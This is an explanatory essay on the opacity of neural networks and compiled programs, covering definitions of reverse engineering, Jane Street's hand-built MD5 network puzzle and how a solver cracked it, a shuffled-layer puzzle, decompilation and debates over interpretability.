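# Why AI Systems Designed by One Party Can Be Hard for Others to Reverse-Engineer

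## Reverse engineering, opacity, and how neural networks differ from written programs

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system produces its behaviour without the designer's explanation. People do this to pumps, chips, computer programs and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A mechanic can often work out a pump in an afternoon, but researchers who have every number inside a modern AI model, and can run it as often as they like, still cannot explain precisely why it picks one word over another.

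Lawyers and software engineers define reverse engineering differently. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, define it as extracting know-how from a human-made artifact, and they explain that it is called "reverse" because other people had already discovered the know-how. They quote the US Supreme Court's 1974 definition as the standard legal one, and it similarly has the engineer start with a known product and work back to how its maker developed or manufactured it. A 1990 software engineering taxonomy, as set out in the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, instead gives reverse engineering two goals, which are to identify a system's components and how they relate, and to represent the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. This definition fits AI better because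 it does not require that anyone ever had the know-how, and much of what happens inside a trained model was never anyone's know-how.

### Predicting, copying, explaining and changing

Someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system may have achieved any of four things, and can achieve one without the others.

One is prediction, the ability to say what the system will do with a given input. A regular user of a vending machine can do this without knowing how it works. But predictions based on past observation are reliable only as far as new cases resemble old ones.

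Copying can take even less understanding. Boat builders could use a competitor's finished hull to make a mould for duplicates, a practice called plug-molding, which some American states banned in the 1970s and 1980s. The copyist gets the exact shape without needing to know why it handles well. Most manufactured goods are harder to copy than hulls because, as Samuelson and Scotchmer observe, much of the know-how stays in the factory. This may be why definitions disagree about the purpose of reverse engineering. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes the goal in *Reverse engineering* as understanding an artifact rather than copying it, while Samuelson and Scotchmer consider making a competing product the most common reason to reverse-engineer in manufacturing. A maker of competing pumps usually has to understand the pump first, whereas anyone can copy a computer file without opening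 it.

Explaining a mechanism means saying what its parts do and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Changing one behaviour safely, without altering the others, is a further step, which engineers classify separately as "reengineering" or "maintenance". An explanation helps a great deal with this but may not be enough, because the person making the change also needs to know what the system is for and which of its oddities are deliberate. That is part of what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the "theory of the program", the designer's working knowledge of why a program has the form it has and how to change it.

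### Source code, compiled code and weights

A programmer writes source code in a programming language, with readable names and often with comments for colleagues. A compiler translates it into object code (also called compiled code), the numerical instructions that a processor executes. Commercial developers generally ship only the object code because, according to Samuelson and Scotchmer, customers want to run the program rather than read it, and developers want to keep the source code as a trade secret. A reverse engineer can still work backwards from object code to an approximation of the source.

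How much of the source someone needs depends on their purpose. The game company Accolade took apart Sega's game programs to learn what a game needed to run on Sega's Genesis console, then sold its own games for the console. An American appeals court accepted this in 1992. Accolade needed only the compatibility requirements, not a full account of Sega's games.

A neural network has no such text behind it. It consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number coming into it by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. The weights and biases together fix what the network computes, and researchers often call the whole collection "the weights" or "the parameters". For the fixed function, the standard choice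 in feedforward networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. Its task is "exclusive or" (XOR): given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. Two neurons sit between the inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output y:

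- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Totals before ReLU | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second is active only when both are on, and the output then subtracts 2 from the count, which brings it back to zero. Without the ReLU, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, whose best approximation of XOR is to output 0.5 for every input.

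All four achievements are easy to see in a network this small. A person can predict its output by memorising four rows, or copy it by writing down nine numbers (four weights into the two neurons, two biases, two output weights and an output bias of zero). The account of counting and subtracting just given explains how the network works and also shows how to change it. Replacing the −2 with −1 makes the network output 1 whenever at least one input is on.

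We can now multiply the first neuron's weights and bias by 0.37 and divide its output weight by 0.37, then do the same for the second neuron with 1.9. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the ones and twos have become 0.37, 2.70, 1.9 and −1.05 (the second and last are rounded). Someone given only these numbers could copy the network as easily as before but would have a harder time explaining it.

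### Opacity as a relation between a system and a reader

The designer of that network understands how it works and the stranger does not, though both have the same nine numbers. It therefore makes sense to treat opacity as a relation between a system and a reader. A system is opaque to a reader who cannot work out how it operates with the access and skill they have.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Ordinary opacity can therefore change over time, since an outsider may eventually work out how a network functions and its designer may later forget. Which elements are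 relevant also depends on the agent, since a step that one mathematician needs in a proof may be trivial to another.

The word "all" makes this a demanding standard, because one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys notes in a footnote that readers can construct their own definitions of partial opacity. Partial opacity is the more useful idea for engineering, since Accolade could have completed its project without understanding most of Sega's code.

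Humphreys considers simulations essentially opaque because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them, even where scientists wrote every rule that the computer follows. A complete record of the computations would not be enough to understand them. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and someone would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Weights present the same difficulty, since a reader can check each multiplication in the rescaled XOR network without noticing that one neuron counts and the other detects a pair.

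However, the idea of *essential* opacity has some tension in it. Humphreys also says that if mathematicians found an analytic solution to a model (roughly, a formula that gives the answer directly), the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. So a limit that seems to come from human nature may instead come from the current state of mathematics, and the claim that a system is beyond all human understanding is a very strong one.

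Alvarado (2021) raises a different objection in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*. Accounts in this tradition trace opacity to some limitation of the person looking, but he argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limitations. The objection seems fair as a point about causes, but it does not refute the relational definition, because a system can be opaque entirely because of its own features and still be opaque *to* somebody, possibly to every human reader.

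For sorting causes, a more practical starting point is Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*. She was writing about systems that classify and rank people and messages, such as spam filters, credit card fraud detection and credit scoring, and she distinguished three forms of opacity:

- intentional secrecy on the part of a company or state;
- technical illiteracy, where the reader lacks the skill to make sense of the code;
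- opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they become useful.

If a lender keeps its scoring rule secret, a court can order the lender to disclose it. If a rejected applicant can't read the code, they can hire a programmer who can. Neither step helps much if the rule consists of millions of learned weights that the lender's own programmers cannot explain.

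Some cases don't fit any of Burrell's forms of opacity very well. A company might publish a program after scrambling it so thoroughly that experts give up trying to understand it. The code is then public, its readers are skilled, and no machine learning is involved. Or the programmers who wrote an old payroll system may have retired, leaving source code that any programmer can read but nobody dares to change.

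### Grown or built

People in AI often say that engineers build ordinary programs but grow AI systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits the saying to his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. A video game character speaks a line because a human programmed it in, Amodei writes, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses some words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He compares training to growing a plant. The developer picks the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis. The developer does not design the mechanisms that emerge inside the network.

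Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain where this gap comes from. Training data consists of inputs paired with desired outputs, so it specifies what the last layer must produce but not what the layers in between should do, which is why engineers call them hidden layers. The usual training method, gradient descent, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Goodfellow and his coauthors simply wrote down a solution for XOR, and they caution that gradient descent would usually not find one with such easily understood whole numbers.

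Amodei's contrast is broadly right, but it should be between written and trained systems rather than between programs and networks. People wrote the XOR network, for example, and the maker of one hand-built puzzle network deliberately made it hard to read. Programs also do many things their programmers didn't intend. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is hard to reconcile with Humphreys's view that by the 1940s computing had begun to exceed what people could inspect. Trained networks are still different, because scientists who run a simulation generally know its rules even though they cannot follow the run, whereas nobody wrote the rules in a trained network's weights.

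Researchers can explain some parts of trained networks through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Amodei describes a car detector in an image-recognition network that responds to active wheel detectors below the car, combined with other visual signals. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, researchers identified more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so on his figures the researchers had found only a few per cent of them. Identifying concepts is also not enough to explain how they produce a given answer.

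### Concealment and complexity

At least five causes can leave a system opaque to everyone except its designer, or to the designer as well:

- The finished system may not carry the labels and visible structure that its designer worked with, because it runs equally well without them.
- The reasons behind the design may stay in the designer's head.
- Complexity that nobody intended may build up as parts interact and later changes pile onto earlier ones.
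- Somebody may obfuscate the system, that is, change it on purpose so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand.
- Training may produce working mechanisms that no person wrote.

This opacity can come from concealment, complexity or both. A rough way to separate them is to imagine that the designer hands over every document and answers every question honestly. Whatever then becomes clear had been hidden, by intent or by neglect, and most of what stays obscure is due to complexity. The test fails if the designer has died or forgotten, since knowledge can also be lost. The rescaled XOR network is opaque until one sentence of explanation makes it obvious. Commercial AI models are harder to classify. A company may keep a model's weights, data and training methods secret, but if Amodei is right, it could publish all of them and still be unable to explain how the model chooses its words.

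## A neural network built by hand to resist reading

In early 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and invited readers to work out what it did. Visitors to the puzzle page typed in a short text and got back a number, which was 0 for nearly everything they tried. People at the firm had built the network by hand, so they knew how it worked in a way that the owners of a trained model do not, while solvers had the same weights but no explanation of them.

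Jane Street's 2026 walkthrough dates the release to February 2025, but early March seems more likely. The firm's puzzle page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, loads the network from a repository named 2025-03-10. The page's edit history went back only about two months when someone copied it on 6 May.

Jane Street presented the network as a pile of tensors (arrays of numbers) found under a neolithic burial mound and advised starting with the last two layers. The sample input was "vegetable dog".

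The designers built the network from logic gates (the XOR network described earlier is one such gate) to block an obvious first attempt at solving it, which is to use gradient descent to search for an input that makes the output something other than 0. Gradient descent can adjust an input as well as weights, but only if small changes to the input produce small changes in the output. In this network the output stays at 0, so there is no gradient to follow. The designers wanted solvers to think about what the network was computing, and weren't sure that anybody would succeed. By May 2025 the puzzle page listed nine people or teams who had solved it.

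### Reading the last two layers

The walkthrough follows a university student, whom the firm calls Alex, who plotted some of the weights and immediately saw that they were whole numbers. Gradient descent rarely produces whole numbers, so a person must have set them. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's write-up, counts 2,721 layers of weights, and every weight its author sampled was also a whole number.

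The last layer is a single neuron with 48 inputs. Its first sixteen weights are 1, the next sixteen are −2 and the last sixteen are 1 again. The layer before it contains three groups of sixteen neurons, which all receive the same sixteen values and differ only in their biases, by 1 from each group to the next. Alex realised that three neurons, one from each group, together test whether a byte (a whole number from 0 to 255) equals a stored target. If v is the byte and x is the target, the last two layers compute

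ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

With a target of x = 5, four different bytes give these results:

| v | ReLU(v − 6) | ReLU(v − 5) | ReLU(v − 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 − 6 + 4 = 0 |

Below the target, all three neurons are off. Above it, if v exceeds x by n, the sum is (n − 1) − 2n + (n + 1), which is always zero. The third neuron is on by itself only at the target.

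The final neuron adds the sixteen results and a bias of −15, so sixteen matches give 1, fifteen give 0, and fewer give a negative total. The walkthrough reports 0 for a failed match while the other solver's write-up reports −15, probably because only the walkthrough includes a final ReLU.

The middle group's biases are the targets with a minus sign, so a first bias of −199 means that the first byte must be 199. After studying two layers, Alex knew the sixteen numbers that the rest of the network had to produce, but not how it produced them from a piece of text.

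### From two million nodes to 75,000

Alex spent hours tracing connections through smaller parts of the network, without success, and then tried software. A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve efficiently even when there are very many of them. A ReLU becomes linear only once the sign of its input is known. Alex therefore added a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU's input was negative, which turned the network into an *integer* linear program, and ran a solver on it. With n yes-or-no variables, a solver may have to rule out as many as 2ⁿ combinations, and this one ran for a long time without finishing.

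So he set about shrinking the network. In around 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons simply passed a value along. This is a side effect of the layered design, because each layer receives numbers only from the one before it. If a much later layer needs a number, every layer in between has to copy it. Alex applied a few simplifications over and over:

- A neuron with one incoming connection of weight 1 just copies its input, so he merged it with the neuron that feeds it.
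- If all of a neuron's incoming weights are positive, and its bias isn't negative, its total can't fall below zero, because the numbers arriving from earlier ReLUs never do. The ReLU then has no effect, and he could connect the neuron's inputs directly to the next layer.
- Two neurons in the same layer with identical inputs always have the same activation, so one can stand in for both.

With steps like these, he cut the number of nodes from about 2 million to 75,000. None of these steps changed what the network computed, and he could apply them all without knowing what that was.

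The solver still didn't finish. Alex then went through the network layer by layer, calculating the largest value each neuron could reach, and found that many neurons could only be 0 or 1. That suited a different kind of software, a SAT (satisfiability) solver, which tries to assign true or false to a large number of variables so that a set of logical conditions all hold. He gave it a variable for every value every neuron could take, about 200,000 in total. In a day it reduced them to 20,000, but it got no further.

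### Recognising MD5

Alex then stopped studying the network and thought about the person who had made it. He reasoned that a puzzle should have a solution, and that a SAT solver could probably have found it if the designer had used random weights. He concluded that the core of the network had to contain something that couldn't be solved by search. He suspected a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert.

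The best-known examples are cryptographic hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a fixed number of bytes. A website can store the hash of a password instead of the password, and compare hashes when someone logs in. A network that ends by comparing sixteen bytes with sixteen stored targets looks a lot like a password check.

The layer widths seemed to fit, since they followed a pattern of length 48 that repeated 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks of computation, and it turned out that roughly all of them did. This was a loose clue (MD5, for one, has 64 steps), but it gave him something to test. He typed texts into the network and compared the values at its second-to-last layer with various hashes of the same texts, which he computed with ordinary software. Of the common hash functions, only MD5, which dates from the early 1990s and produces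 16 bytes, matched. The network's 55-character limit fits too, since that is the longest text MD5 can process as a single block.

Alex had therefore spent days trying to invert MD5 with his software. hxp, a team that sets hacking puzzles, once released a joke paper claiming to do this, and later had to explain that nobody, including hxp, had a feasible method. Cryptographers can construct two texts with the same MD5 hash, but that doesn't help them find a text that matches a hash someone else has chosen.

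### An accidental bug and a list of words

Alex still hoped for a way through, because he had noticed that the network differed from MD5 by producing the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He spent the next two days finding out why. He had Gemini, Google's AI model, write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables as it ran, and searched the network for neurons with the same values. This let him match the neurons to the steps of the algorithm and trace a long text to the step where the network diverged from MD5.

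The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 uses the text's length in bits in its calculation and writes that length as a series of bytes, none of which can exceed 255. A text of 48 characters is 384 bits long, so the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256). The network produced 384, 0, 0, 0. A later circuit then converted the 384 into binary digits, which should each be 0 or 1, and got 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. By this arithmetic, the error starts at exactly 32 characters (256 bits), not just above 32 as stated in the walkthrough.

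Alex worked out how to write a modified version of MD5 that behaved like the faulty network, but it looked just as hard to invert as the original. He had thought the bug might help him invert the network, and only the designers could tell him that it was a mistake, which he learned when he wrote to Jane Street.

They also encouraged him to try again. The remaining step was to guess texts, hash them and compare the results with the target. The firm had deliberately made this easy by choosing two lowercase English words separated by a space and leaving small hints about the format. The code for the puzzle page, for instance, has the comment "two words?" next to "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried this with a list of the 10,000 most popular words, but the list was too short. He found the answer with a longer one.

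According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, the text was "bitter lesson". The phrase refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. The write-up prints the target hash in two versions that differ by one digit, so at least one is wrong, but the phrase fits the firm's description of the answer.

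### Size, irreversibility and human habits

The network was large mostly because of how its designers had written it. An MD5 program takes up a page or two of code, while the network fills 1.1 gigabytes. MD5 repeatedly adds numbers and discards any overflow, and the designers needed around 20 layers to build a circuit for this. Alex's mechanical simplifications removed more than 96% of the nodes. The remaining 75,000 were still far too many to trace by hand, but he could tell what they were for once he had an ordinary MD5 program to compare them with.

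The one-way function created a separate problem that has little to do with neural networks. Alex was asking his solvers to find an input for a given output, and they would presumably have failed on a clean, well-commented MD5 program as well. Their failure was therefore poor evidence that the network was hard to understand. By the time he had diagnosed the bug, Alex knew at least one thing about the network's workings that its designers did not, but he still couldn't name a single text that made it output 1. A great many such texts almost certainly exist, but nobody knows how to find them from the hash. There are more than 10⁶¹ possible texts of 31 printable characters and only about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, so on average each hash belongs to an enormous number of texts.

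Knowledge of how people behave made the search possible. A random text has one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of producing a given hash, but a list of 100,000 words yields only 10¹⁰ pairs, which a computer testing a million pairs a second would get through in under three hours. Identifying MD5 also depended on a guess that a designer who needed a one-way function would pick a standard one. If the firm had invented its own, Alex would have had no reference program to help him identify the neurons. The same way of thinking also led him to lose two days on the bug.

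A solver can also find the answer while ignoring nearly all of the network. The second solver's method reads the target hash from the last two layers, hashes a list of likely phrases and stops at the first match, which takes about 1.2 seconds. But the solver drew up the list from Sutton's essay, and its first entry was the answer, so that time doesn't show how long the search would take someone who didn't already suspect the right phrase.

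The designers could have explained the network in one sentence, by saying that it computes the MD5 hash of the text and compares the hash with sixteen stored bytes. This suggests that the network was hard to read mainly because they concealed what it did. MD5 is complicated, but the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, who designed it, published it in 1992, and many programmers know it. The network's designers also didn't scramble it very thoroughly by the standards of the formal theory of obfuscation, since they left the integer weights, the repeating layers and the target bytes visible.

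### Putting a trained network back together

For its second puzzle, the firm trained a neural network and shuffled its layers, and solvers had to put them back in order. The firm announced the puzzle in a sponsor's message on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early February 2026. The puzzle text described the network as an extremely valuable trading model that somebody had dropped.

Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, describes what solvers had to work with. There were 97 pieces, one of which produced the final output. The other 96 belonged together in 48 blocks of two layers, and each block adds a correction to the numbers that it receives:

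new x = x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is a list of 48 numbers, W_in and W_out are the matrices (tables) of weights in the block's first and second layers, and b_in and b_out are the biases. The firm also supplied the code for such a block and 10,000 rows of data, including the original model's predictions. A solver could tell first layers from second layers by their shapes. That left 48! (48 × 47 × 46 × ... × 1) ways of pairing them and another 48! ways of ordering the pairs, or about 10¹²² possibilities. This is far more than the number of possible MD5 hashes, but the search proved much easier than the one for MD5.

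To find out which layers belonged together, Park trained a network of the same design on the same data and looked for patterns in it. When Park multiplied the two matrices from a single block, the diagonal entries of the product were strongly negative. This happens because training works well only if signals neither grow nor shrink much as they pass through the blocks. In the simplest case, with one number in place of 48, a block multiplies small changes in its input by 1 + r, where r varies with the input. For the signal to keep its size, (1 + r)² = 1 + 2r + r² has to average 1, so 2r + r² has to average zero. Because r² is never negative, r has to be negative on average, which means the correction slightly opposes the input. Park proves a matching result for matrices, assuming that each block preserves the size of signals in this sense and that each ReLU is active half the time.

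Park then scored all 2,304 possible pairs by dividing the size of the diagonal's sum by the overall size of the product matrix. Correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and no incorrect pair scored above 0.58.

To order the blocks, Park first sorted them by the overall size of their second-layer weights, because later blocks tend to make larger corrections. Park's program then went through the list, swapping neighbours whenever this brought the network's predictions closer to the recorded ones. After 72 swaps the error was zero. The method works because each block makes only a small correction, so putting two neighbours in the wrong order adds little error, and the error falls steadily as the order improves. This kind of gradual search doesn't work on MD5, because changing one letter of a text scrambles the whole hash. A guess that matches three of the target bytes is no closer to the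 answer than one that matches none.

Others solved it too. Arkved used a very similar approach in *I dropped a neural net*. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes a solution that its author developed with extensive use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It runs in 3.5 minutes on the cheapest Mac Mini of its generation.

Park and Arkved both used regularities that training had left in the weights to rebuild the network so precisely that its predictions matched the original's, but neither explains what the network computes. Park tried to find out what the 48 input measurements were, found this "very difficult, if not impossible", and suspected that the data might be synthetic. The firm could have told them the order of the layers and the origin of the data. It's much less clear that it could have told them what each block contributes,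 since nobody at the firm wrote the blocks.

Later in 2026 the firm set a harder challenge, in which it hid behaviours inside trained language models and asked people to find the inputs that triggered them. According to Patel, in *Dwarkesh Podcast*, it used about 20,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time to train three such models. The firm's own figures, reported in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, show that about 15 people solved a warm-up model, three fully solved the first of the main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. The firm meant the first 15 digits of pi to trigger the warm-up model's hidden behaviour, but the behaviour often appeared when somebody merely mentioned pi.

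## Names and structure that a finished system does not carry

Jane Street's first puzzle was a network whose designers presumably had names for its parts, such as "adder" or "length counter", but the file they published contained only weights. Most commercial software loses its names in a similar way, often without anyone meaning to hide them. Programmers choose names so that they and their colleagues can read the code, and the program runs without them.

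### What a compiler discards

The following function, in the programming language C, works out a parking fee of 4 pounds an hour with 3 pounds off for members:

```c
int parking_fee(int hours, int is_member) {
    int fee = hours * 4;            // pounds
    if (is_member) fee = fee - 3;   // members' discount
    return fee;
}
```

A compiler for an ordinary desktop processor could turn it into five instructions, which take up 16 bytes:

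```
lea    eax, [rdi*4]
lea    edx, [rax-3]
test   esi, esi
cmovne eax, edx
ret
```

Names such as eax and edx refer to registers, small storage slots inside the processor. The program multiplies the hours by 4 to get the fee, calculates a second fee that is 3 lower, and uses the lower one if the other input isn't zero. The file itself holds only numbers, which this listing shows in a form that is easier for people to read.

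A decompiler is a tool that translates such instructions back into something like source code. It would produce roughly this:

```c
int sub_401000(int a1, int a2) {
    int v1 = a1 * 4;
    if (a2) v1 = v1 - 3;
    return v1;
}
```

The arithmetic, the constants and the condition have survived. The comments are gone, and the decompiler has generated new names, basing the function's name on its position in memory. Nothing in the 16 bytes shows that the function is about parking. It could equally well mark a quiz, with 4 points for each correct answer and a penalty of 3 for handing it in late.

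Larger programs lose more than this. A programmer might define a customer record with a name, an address and a balance, but the compiled program reads whatever is stored a certain number of bytes from the start of the record. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of how well language models recover source code, that different source programs can compile to the same instructions, so nobody can recover the original with certainty. Compilers also reorganise code to make it faster. They may copy a short function into every place that uses it, and the file may then no longer contain a boundary between the two functions. They may also write out a loop as a series of repeated steps, or delete code that has no effect.

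Some names survive in the finished program. Developers can leave in a symbol table, which lists function names to help with debugging, but they often remove it before release. Functions from shared libraries usually keep their names because the operating system needs those names to connect the program to the library.

The designer can clear up nearly all of this by handing over the source code. By the rough test given earlier, compiled code is therefore opaque mainly because its developers withhold the source, even though the compiler removed the names for practical reasons.

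### How much names help programmers

Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt measured the effect of names in a 2017 experiment, which *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) uses as an example of such studies. They timed 72 professional developers as they searched short pieces of code for a defect. Each developer saw some code with whole words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. On average, they were 19% faster with whole words. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters.

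Dawn Lawrie and colleagues had earlier asked more than 100 programmers to describe what twelve functions did. The programmers understood the functions best when the names were full words, but in many cases the advantage over abbreviations was not statistically significant. *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names* (2021) cites both studies as showing that abbreviations are harder to understand than full words, a slightly stronger claim than Lawrie's results support.

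In 2018 Andrea Schankin and colleagues found that the benefit of descriptive names depends on the task. Their 88 Java developers found errors in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which break the programming language's grammar and can be found without knowing what the code is for. Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues used eye tracking and a form of brain imaging to measure how hard programmers were working. According to *Comprehending Test Code* (2019), they found that poor naming made code harder to understand and hindered developers' work.

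Gains of 14% and 19% are fairly modest, but these experiments probably understate how much a reader loses when a program is compiled. The participants read short snippets in a language they knew, with everything except the names intact. Someone who opens a stripped commercial program may face thousands of unnamed functions, with no types or comments, and has to work out where to start.

Names also show what the code is supposed to do. If the parking function gave the discount to everybody except members, a reader of the source would spot the bug immediately, but a reader of the decompiled version wouldn't, because a2 could mean anything. Alex, the student who worked on the Jane Street puzzle, had the same problem with the bug in that network.

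### The sprinkler network without its labels

John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that neural networks are no harder to interpret than AI systems based on logic, probability or cause and effect. He attributed the common belief that they are harder mostly to labels.

His example is a small model like those in the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his research on causality. The season affects the chance of rain and the chance that somebody runs the sprinkler. Either one can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. This kind of model is called a Bayesian network, or Bayes net. It has a node for each quantity, and each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

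Wentworth replaced the labels with random strings. He also pointed out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep:

| Original labels | Random strings | A model of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| season → sprinkler | qz → fb | season → room temperature |
| season → rain | qz → mw | season → exercise |
| sprinkler → wet sidewalk | fb → kt | room temperature → sleep quality |
| rain → wet sidewalk | mw → kt | exercise → sleep quality |
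| wet sidewalk → slippery | kt → xj | sleep quality → next day's productivity |

(The strings in this table are arbitrary.) Whatever the nodes are called, the probability of any combination of values is

P(qz, fb, mw, kt, xj) = P(qz) · P(fb | qz) · P(mw | qz) · P(kt | fb, mw) · P(xj | kt)

where P(fb | qz) is the probability of fb given qz. A computer that does this calculation never uses the word "sprinkler".

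Wentworth conceded that such models were never meant to connect their nodes to things in the world, but he thinks interpretability is about making that connection. If researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they have learned what the neuron means. The equivalent task for a Bayes net would be to delete the labels and work out what each node stands for, and he sees no reason to think this is easier. A label reading "tree" also doesn't show that a node tracks trees. He suggested that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since their lack of labels at least makes our ignorance obvious.

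This seems right about what a node refers to, but explaining a system involves more than that. Someone who has only the random strings can still see that kt depends directly on fb and mw, and that qz can affect xj only through the nodes between them. A label can also record a fact. If the value for "sprinkler" comes from a sensor on the valve, the designer knows what that node stands for, and other people can learn it from the label.

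Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had warned much earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he has to prove, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott's advice was to call the loop G0034, which looks like a name the programming language Lisp would generate automatically, and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, should have had a much duller name about searching networks.

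### Three objections to Wentworth's argument

Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title went too far. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic model needs only 5, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, the probabilistic model may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody will understand either one. Byrnes expected probabilistic models to have at least millions of nodes by the time they could match human intelligence, and he was alarmed that people working on them seemed not to expect a problem. Another commenter disagreed, pointing to large simulators such as the Unity game engine, which people wrote and can work with even though they may be too complex for any one person to understand.

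James Payor objected that although a big Bayes net may be illegible, the procedure that uses it is a known inference algorithm, which combines the probabilities in a fixed way. A neural network has no such constraint, so it has more room for dangerous computations and more that needs inspecting. Wentworth restated this as a thought experiment. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a particular inference algorithm on a big Bayes net, that would be enormous progress, even if they still had no idea what the nodes meant. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly already knows which algorithm is running. Wentworth at least partly accepted the argument, but noted that a neural network and a Bayes net are both circuits in which each part computes from its neighbours.

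The Jane Street puzzle gives some support to Payor, since Alex could make sense of individual neurons only after he had identified the algorithm.

Alex Mennen replied that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". An engineer can produce an interpretable neural network by deciding what each neuron will mean and then setting the weights accordingly. Models with neat labels really are more interpretable, because people wrote them instead of training them.

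Mennen's reply fits the small XOR network. Jane Street's MD5 network is a harder case, because it was hard to understand without its designers' explanation even though people wrote it too. So writing a system by hand guarantees at most that *someone* knows what the parts mean. Large systems are also harder to label because people have limited time. At ten seconds each, a billion labels would take one person more than 300 years of nonstop work. Another commenter in the discussion similarly argued that any network big enough to be interesting is too big for its programmers to label.

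### Weights as a compiled program

In his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah compared a trained network's weights to a compiled program. He compared the network's architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of that machine's memory. A variable in the program corresponds to a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that represents something meaningful.

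A set of weights is like a compiled program in some respects. Both contain everything needed to produce the behaviour, but neither is easy for people to read. To understand either one, somebody has to divide a long list of numbers into meaningful parts and work out what the parts do. Reverse engineers have done this with compiled programs for decades, which is a reason for some optimism about neural networks.

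Reverse-engineering a trained network differs from reverse-engineering a compiled program in what the engineer is trying to recover. A compiled program came from source code that a person wrote or at least could have read, so the engineer can expect to find the loops, functions and variables that programming languages are built around. Nobody wrote source code for a trained network's weights. The network's mechanisms may have a simple description, but this isn't guaranteed, and there is no original source code to check a description against.

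Compiled programs also keep more of their structure than weights do. In the parking function, one instruction only subtracts 3, and a single register holds the fee while that instruction runs. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that in a trained network, a concept a person would recognise often corresponds to a combination of many neurons, so even finding the variables is a research problem.

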